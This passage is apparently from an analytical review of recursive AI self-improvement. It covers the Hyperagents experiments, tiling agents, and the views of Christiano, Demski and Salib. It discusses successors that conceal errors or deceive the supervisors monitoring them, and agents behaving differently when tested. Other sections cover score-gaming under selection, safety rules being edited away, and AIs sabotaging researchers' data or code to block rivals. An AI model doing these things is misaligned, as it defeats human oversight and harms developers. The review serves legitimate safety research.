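| Same system, but the starting meta agent makes every change | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Same system without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with its fixed prompt adapted to the tasks by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

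Removing either the editable improver or the archive made the results significantly worse. But the full system's lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an editable improver can replace adapting the prompt to each task by hand, but only weak evidence that it does better than hand adaptation.

The low starting scores also make the progress look larger than it was. The first agent scored zero in paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from correcting the format. A later version that accepted 99 percent of papers was right 49 percent of the time, so a rise from about 0.49 to 0.71 better shows how much the agents learned about judging papers. An existing reviewer program designed by people scored 0.63.

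Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the improvers had learned anything that applied to other tasks. They took hyperagents developed on reviews and robots, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 rounds to produce a grader for solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The best graders scored 0.630, while those produced by the original meta agent scored 0. Nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent, the part that makes the changes. Transferring it alone gave a gain of 0.620, compared with 0.100 for transferring only the task agent.

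The code suggests that this ability came from tools the meta agents had built, without being told to, for recording the scores of earlier versions and storing explanations of what had worked. They may also have learned to fix badly formatted answers, which had again caused the initial score of zero. There are only four possible grades, so a program that always gave the most common one in the correct format would score at least 0.25.

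The evidence that improvements build on one another is weaker. When the transferred hyperagents could keep changing their meta agents for 200 rounds, they scored 0.640 in grading, compared with 0.610 for hyperagents that started from scratch. The difference was not significant. Starting from a good existing grader, the system raised accuracy on the full set of solutions from 0.561 to 0.601.

A further experiment let the hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents. They began with random choice and averaged 0.491 on the review and robot tasks, compared with 0.428 when the choice stayed random and 0.532 with the human-designed rule. None of these differences was significant either.

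In all these settings progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed problems and scoring may be responsible, and do not claim to have shown unlimited or accelerating improvement. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) likewise treats a system's ability to revise itself as evidence that it improves recursively, but not that it can do so without limit.

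### The introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in the preprint *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose another reason why self-improvement levels off. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. They conjecture that self-improvement has a similar threshold, which a system crosses when it can simulate and modify itself using a complete description of its own program.

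Their main theorem about this threshold concerns finite programs that meet three conditions:

- **Self-containment.** Nothing outside the program supplies its source code.
- **Directed change.** The program works out each change itself. Random damage and edits by others do not count.
- **Complete control.** The program can write any text into any region of its code, leave the rest unchanged, and still have this ability afterwards.

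The theorem states that such a program must contain a description of its whole working part, and a mechanism that rebuilds the full code from the description. The proof has two steps:

1. Consider a change that alters nothing. The new program is then identical to the old one, so the old program must be able to output its entire code.
2. The program cannot contain a literal copy of itself next to its other code, because a part of a finite text is shorter than the whole. It must therefore generate the copy from a description.

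It may seem impossible for a text to generate itself, but this instruction does so:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the instruction. The words in quotation marks are the description, and the words before them are directions for using it. Programs that print their own code work the same way.

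Step 1 assumes that a program changes itself by writing out a complete successor. But a program that overwrites one of its lines in place doesn't need to output the others, just as someone can fix a typo in a file without retyping the rest.

A system that can access its code from outside does not need a built-in description of itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang accept this, but they do not count such a system's self-modification as autonomous. By this standard, neither Gödel Agent nor a hyperagent is self-contained, because Gödel Agent reads its code through the programming language it runs in, and a hyperagent is given the location of its files. Ordinary computers readily give programs this access. Neural networks are a harder case, because they have far too many numerical weights for a language model to read as text. But a training program can change the weights without the model reading them.

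The theorem therefore does not explain why the hyperagents stopped improving. According to the preprint, crossing the threshold would not guarantee better performance, and nobody has a single measure of complexity that would locate the threshold for language models.

The preprint also argues that a program of the kind it describes can reach every other program through a series of self-modifications, including programs without its original safety rules. It concludes that only a barrier outside the program can guarantee those rules. The first claim is too strong as stated, because a program whose editing rule always returns the program unchanged fits the preprint's definition but never becomes another program. The proof doesn't cover such cases because it replaces the program's own editing rule with one that works through all the possibilities.

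Only a program's own procedure for making changes protects a safety rule stored in its editable code, and a program that can edit everything may also edit that procedure. This is a good reason to keep the scoring and the sandbox where the system can't change them, as the Hyperagents experiments did.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also apply Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can determine, for every possible successor, whether that successor's performance reaches a given level. Benchmarks avoid this limit by testing a successor only on a finite set of problems, but they don't establish how it will behave on others.

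### Higher scores and lasting goals

The experiments with Gödel Agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents measured whether later versions scored higher, not whether goals or constraints persist when a system rewrites itself. In the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, the smallest group of papers, with 60, covers the foundations, limits and safety of self-improvement.

A rising score is poor evidence that a self-improving system will keep its goal, because the goal is part of the fixed test. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagent system apply this test to every new version, and versions that do badly rarely become parents. Later versions might do something quite different if the tests stopped. Selection by score can also favor versions that exploit weaknesses in the scoring instead of doing the task better.

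The same problem affects constraints. The hyperagents stayed within their sandbox, but the sandbox would have confined them regardless of their code. To test persistence, researchers could give the first agent a rule that does not affect its score, such as keeping a readable record of every change, and count how many of its descendants still follow it. If each rewrite had a 1 percent chance of removing the rule, and no later rewrite restored it, about 61 percent of the lines of descent would still have it after 50 rewrites. If following the rule took time that the agent could spend on the test problems, agents without it might score higher and have more descendants, so the rule would disappear faster.

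The records of one Hyperagents run show how much a property can drift. In paper review, version 55 accepted 25 percent of papers, version 64 accepted 53 percent, and version 66 accepted 94 percent after an attempt to make the reviews less harsh went too far. The meta agent noticed the problem because accuracy had fallen to 52 percent, and rewrote the instructions. If the change had not affected the score, the system would have had little reason to look for it.

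## Whether self-improvement needs a formal theory of trust

The hyperagents raised their scores without proving anything about their successors, and software companies replace old versions of their programs when the new ones pass tests. A self-improving AI might likewise need only good general judgement and careful testing. Paul Christiano argues for roughly this view in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. He had helped refine Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's formal results at a MIRI workshop in November 2012, according to the announcement *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*.

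### A successor's value as one more estimate

Christiano considers an agent A that shares our values and estimates any quantity, empirical or mathematical, as well as we do. A is thinking about building an agent B. The expected utility of a world that contains B is a quantity like any other, so A will not predictably overrate or underrate it. If B would pursue the same values well, A will recognize this and weigh it against the risks.

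He concludes that researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, because a system that reasons as well as people must be able to make such estimates. People could also leave the problem to a human-level AI that shares their values, since it would be as good as they are at judging whether a design is reliable.

The conclusion follows, but the assumption about A is very strong. "Any quantity" includes the value of an agent more capable than A, which is the estimate that causes the trouble. Demski and colleagues could prove their main tiling theorem only by assuming that an agent never underestimates its own later choice. Christiano can reply that people somehow make such estimates, but people have never handed control to a machine that outperforms them at everything, so nobody knows how good their estimates would be. An agent that is only as good as people may also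 share their mistakes. If both we and A think that B will keep the tank cool with probability 0.99, and the true figure is 0.90, we cannot predict A's error because we make the same one.

Christiano also rejects the kind of trust that the Löbian obstacle rules out. An agent with all its own reflection axioms would have to accept whatever it proves, regardless of other evidence. He thinks an agent should treat its own judgements like those of wise colleagues, as strong evidence that new information can overturn. In his view, people trust themselves because experience has shown them to be fairly reliable, not because of an axiom.

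He applies this to the sentence "I give this sentence a probability below one half". If an agent learns that it has given the sentence a probability of 49 percent, it has learned something new and can change its mind. The sentence must refer to the earlier probability, because otherwise the agent's new belief would make the sentence false.

Christiano leaves open how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, and how the output of a reasoning process can count as evidence. Logical induction partly answers these questions for an agent's own later estimates, but not for a successor that runs a different program.

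### Ten improvements instead of a billion

One argument for formal methods is that a self-improving system might change itself so many times that even a tiny risk per change would add up. Suppose it rewrites itself a billion times, and people want the chance of any harmful rewrite to stay below 1 percent. If the risks are independent, each rewrite can have only about a one in 100 billion chance of being harmful, and no ordinary test could establish a risk that low.

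Christiano thinks tens of changes is more realistic. Ten improvements of 30 percent each multiply efficiency by 1.3^10, or more than 13. By then the system would be so much better at designing AI that the work people did in advance would be obsolete. To keep the total risk over ten changes to 1 percent, each change can carry a risk of about one in 1,000.

Installing changes in batches would not slow progress much. While designers wait to complete a batch that will make them 30 percent faster, they work at no less than 1/1.3, or 77 percent, of the speed they would have reached by installing each change immediately. A batch of many small changes is also less likely to fail than it would be if the changes failed independently, because related changes tend to fail together. And if the new version is only slightly more productive, the old one can follow its arguments and check its finished work.

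This is a good reply to anyone who multiplies a tiny risk by a billion. But the arithmetic limits only the number of changes that people have to prepare themselves. The system that is 13 times as efficient still has to approve its own successors, using standards it inherited through ten rounds of change. Greater efficiency may not improve those standards, since a system can produce designs 13 times as fast without getting better at telling which will keep its goal.

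### Standards of reasoning that an agent passes on

People who build an AI decide, at least implicitly, which kinds of reasoning it will accept. If they leave out a valid kind, the AI may regard such reasoning as a mistake and design successors that also reject it. Every successor would pass inspection by the AI that built it, so the flaw could become permanent.

Christiano replies that an agent wanting to predict well will adopt whatever patterns of reasoning lead to correct predictions, including the laws of arithmetic. People have debated and revised the rules of logic over time to fit the facts. Even if human brains have some logic built in, it came from natural selection, which does not use logical reasoning.

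His reply works for any pattern of reasoning that is often tested in practice. A tank controller that did not use statistics would forecast temperatures poorly and would soon have evidence of the problem. Permanent handovers are much rarer, so an agent gets little feedback on how well it judges them.

Better predictions also don't settle which decision rule to use. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that follows causal decision theory and one that takes only the closed box can agree on every prediction, including how much each will probably win, and still choose differently. Soares and Fallenstein argued that an agent that starts with causal decision theory would only partly fix that theory's fault when it rewrites itself. Christiano's reply is about prediction, so it doesn't answer their objection.

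### Errors that hide themselves

Christiano agrees that the worst errors are those that give the successor a reason to conceal them. He expects them to be rare, because a faulty change would have to leave the program working almost exactly as intended while altering what it works toward. He offers several further reasons for confidence in testing:

- An unexpected situation is unlikely to disable several independent supervisors at once.
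- Earlier versions can watch their successors at work. To deceive them, a successor has to calculate when deception would pay, and its supervisors can monitor that calculation.
- Builders can choose a design that no small slip would turn into a convincing deceiver, because everything in between either fails to work or is obviously harmful.
- Rare bugs matter most when an adversary searches for them, as a hacker does, and AI design normally has no such adversary.

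The claim that such errors are rare is doubtful for systems that learn their goals in training. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests. Each chest required a key, and in training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers then gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, including the useless ones, before it opened the last chest. The AI had learned to value keys, and its behavior in training had given no sign of this.

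The experiment also supports testing, since a new environment exposed the error. But this AI was not trying to hide anything. One that understood it was being tested could have ignored the spare keys until the test was over. In *Abram Demski*, his page for the AI safety mentoring program MATS, Demski makes the general point that observations of intelligent agents are harder to generalize, because agents can break an otherwise reliable pattern, often deliberately.

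Monitoring a successor's calculations would be a strong defense if supervisors could understand them. Salib wrote in 2024 that nobody knew how to determine a trained system's subgoals, because training scatters them across billions of numerical parameters. Even without an adversary, an automated search can have the same effect as one, as when the proposer kept trying designs until one passed the statistical checker. Christiano's reply about adversaries therefore applies better to engineers looking for bugs in good faith than to such a search.

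### The reliability of proofs about the world

Bill Hibbard raises a different objection to proof in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that proofs about people or tanks, unlike proofs in pure arithmetic, are no more reliable than statistical estimates because they assume arbitrary prior probabilities. He adds that the laws of physics are not settled, and since an agent runs on physical hardware, we cannot be absolutely certain even about its internal states.

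Hibbard also considers logical goals brittle. The rule "do not kill any humans or allow them to be killed" may be impossible to obey if every available action leads to a death. An agent that requires proof then has no basis for choosing an action, while one that maximizes utility can still choose the least bad one. He further argues that requiring logical certainty makes an agent too inefficient to behave intelligently.

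A proof cannot be more certain than its premises, but it can still be more reliable than an estimate. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a set of axioms about heat are all true. Then there is at least a 95% chance that every conclusion validly derived from them is true, even if there are 10,000 conclusions. A statistical checker that relies on the same axioms can make a new mistake about each design, so its risk of failure grows with the number of designs even when the axioms are true.

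The objection is also weaker against proof as a research model, which is how Fallenstein and Soares used it. Hibbard's alternative design combines eight mechanisms, and he expects a proposal that complex to contain errors.

### Demski's move from proof to probability

Demski now agrees with much of the criticism of proof-based agents. In a reply to a comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, he writes that he has lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling. He thinks that probabilistic results can be strong enough and that their solutions look much less suspicious. He also thinks that maximizing expected value better describes how agents behave.

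In the older approach, an agent had to prove that each of its actions was safe. Demski would rather prove safety properties of the whole system, show that those properties tile under reasonable assumptions, and check what happens when the assumptions are slightly false. The agent doesn't need to prove anything. Demski still expects reasoning similar to Löb's theorem to matter for cooperation between agents, though he hopes to replace the theorem there with a related result by Payor.

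Demski accepts Christiano's point that an agent needs no axiom of self-trust, but not his claim that the problem will resolve itself. Demski holds that a safety technique is only as good as the argument for it. He wants researchers to identify every assumption and connect them in a rigorous argument, and he thinks they do not yet know how to do this for one agent's trust in another. He does not ask for a proof of absolute safety from no assumptions, which he calls impossible.

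He also thinks tiling results are useful when people forbid an AI to modify itself. If the AI would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its builders are in effect working against it and must never give it that chance. They would do better to design constraints that the AI would choose to keep.

A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* suggested an easier target, a learning system with one fixed level that is still general enough for the rest to become very powerful. Demski replied that builders who don't know what algorithm the system has learned cannot rule out that it contains agents with their own views on self-improvement. Proving what the system would eventually settle into is not enough either, because interesting learning systems take too long to settle.

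But Christiano's question about priorities remains open. Demski says that tiling results are still very theoretical and far from yielding advice that isn't obvious. If human-level AI arrives before they do, its builders will have to rely on testing and judgement, even if these are inadequate.

### An AI that cannot align its successor

Christiano's agent shares our values. Salib argues that an AI with other goals would have good reason not to improve itself. People fear advanced AI because a highly capable system can have almost any goal, resources and self-preservation help with nearly all goals, and it is hard to align an AI, or make its goals match its builder's. An AI thinking about a more capable successor faces the same three difficulties.

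Salib argues that an AI gains no advantage from being able to copy the formula that its designers used to reward it. Suppose a formula rewards an AI for making paper clips, and the AI learns to value bending metal into clips. It trains a successor with the same formula, and the successor discovers that casting clips is faster and comes to value casting. The successor is an improvement according to the formula, but it fails by the first AI's own goal because it uses up metal that the first AI wants to bend.

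Whether an AI holds back depends on when it becomes able to improve itself, recognize this danger and align a successor. In Salib's analysis, it stops improving itself for a time if it recognizes the danger before it can align a successor. He expects this order because most people can understand the danger, but nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a while at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs have any influence over it.

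The danger alone does not show that an AI would wait. Suppose it expects to achieve 20 percent of its goal if it stays as it is, 90 percent with a successor that shares the goal, and nothing with one that does not. Building the successor is the better choice if the chance of a shared goal is above 0.2/0.9, or about 22 percent. Salib's conclusion requires the AI's chance of building a successor that shares its goal to be low compared with what it can achieve unaided. It also requires the AI to choose in order to protect its goals, whereas the hyperagents rewrite their code because they are instructed to.

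Several readers objected that an AI could improve itself without creating a separate successor. Salib replied on the Alignment Forum (as petersalib) that the danger is the same either way, because the changed AI might not share the old goals and, if it didn't, would not want to change back. A backup therefore helps only if something other than the changed AI decides whether to restore it.

This answer is convincing for retraining but weaker for changes that leave the learned goals alone, such as buying faster hardware or running more copies of the AI. Salib accepts that better hardware is relatively low-risk, though he thinks a large increase in speed might change an AI's priorities. He warns that a copy becomes a rival if each AI wants to bend the most metal itself, and that large groups often act against the aims of their members. But if a controller only wants the tank to stay cool, a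 copy would help it. The Hyperagents experiments also show that the software around an unchanged language model can improve considerably.

Competition may force an AI to improve even if it would rather wait. In the example, if rivals will leave the AI with only 5 percent of its goal unless it improves, it should accept any successor with more than about a 6 percent chance of sharing the goal. Expecting to be replaced by a newer model could have the same effect.

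Salib replies that AIs may coordinate better than people do. Only a few AIs would be able to improve themselves at first, they could show one another their code, and exact copies could predict each other's choices. He also suggests that in AI development, holding back may be best as long as everyone else holds back, which would make agreement easier than in a Prisoner's Dilemma. But as he acknowledges, showing code helps only if the other AI can understand it. An AI that could read a rival's goals well enough to rely on its promises could probably also check a successor's goals, and would then have less reason to hold back.

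People may keep building more capable systems whatever the existing ones prefer. Salib suggests that AIs might prevent this by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code, which would be a serious danger in itself. His argument also excludes tools with no awareness of any goals. People could use such tools to improve AI, and he considers them a serious danger too. In a Lawfare podcast about the paper, he claims only that if AIs learn to recognize the risk first, the danger from self-improvement is "somewhat lower" than the usual account suggests.
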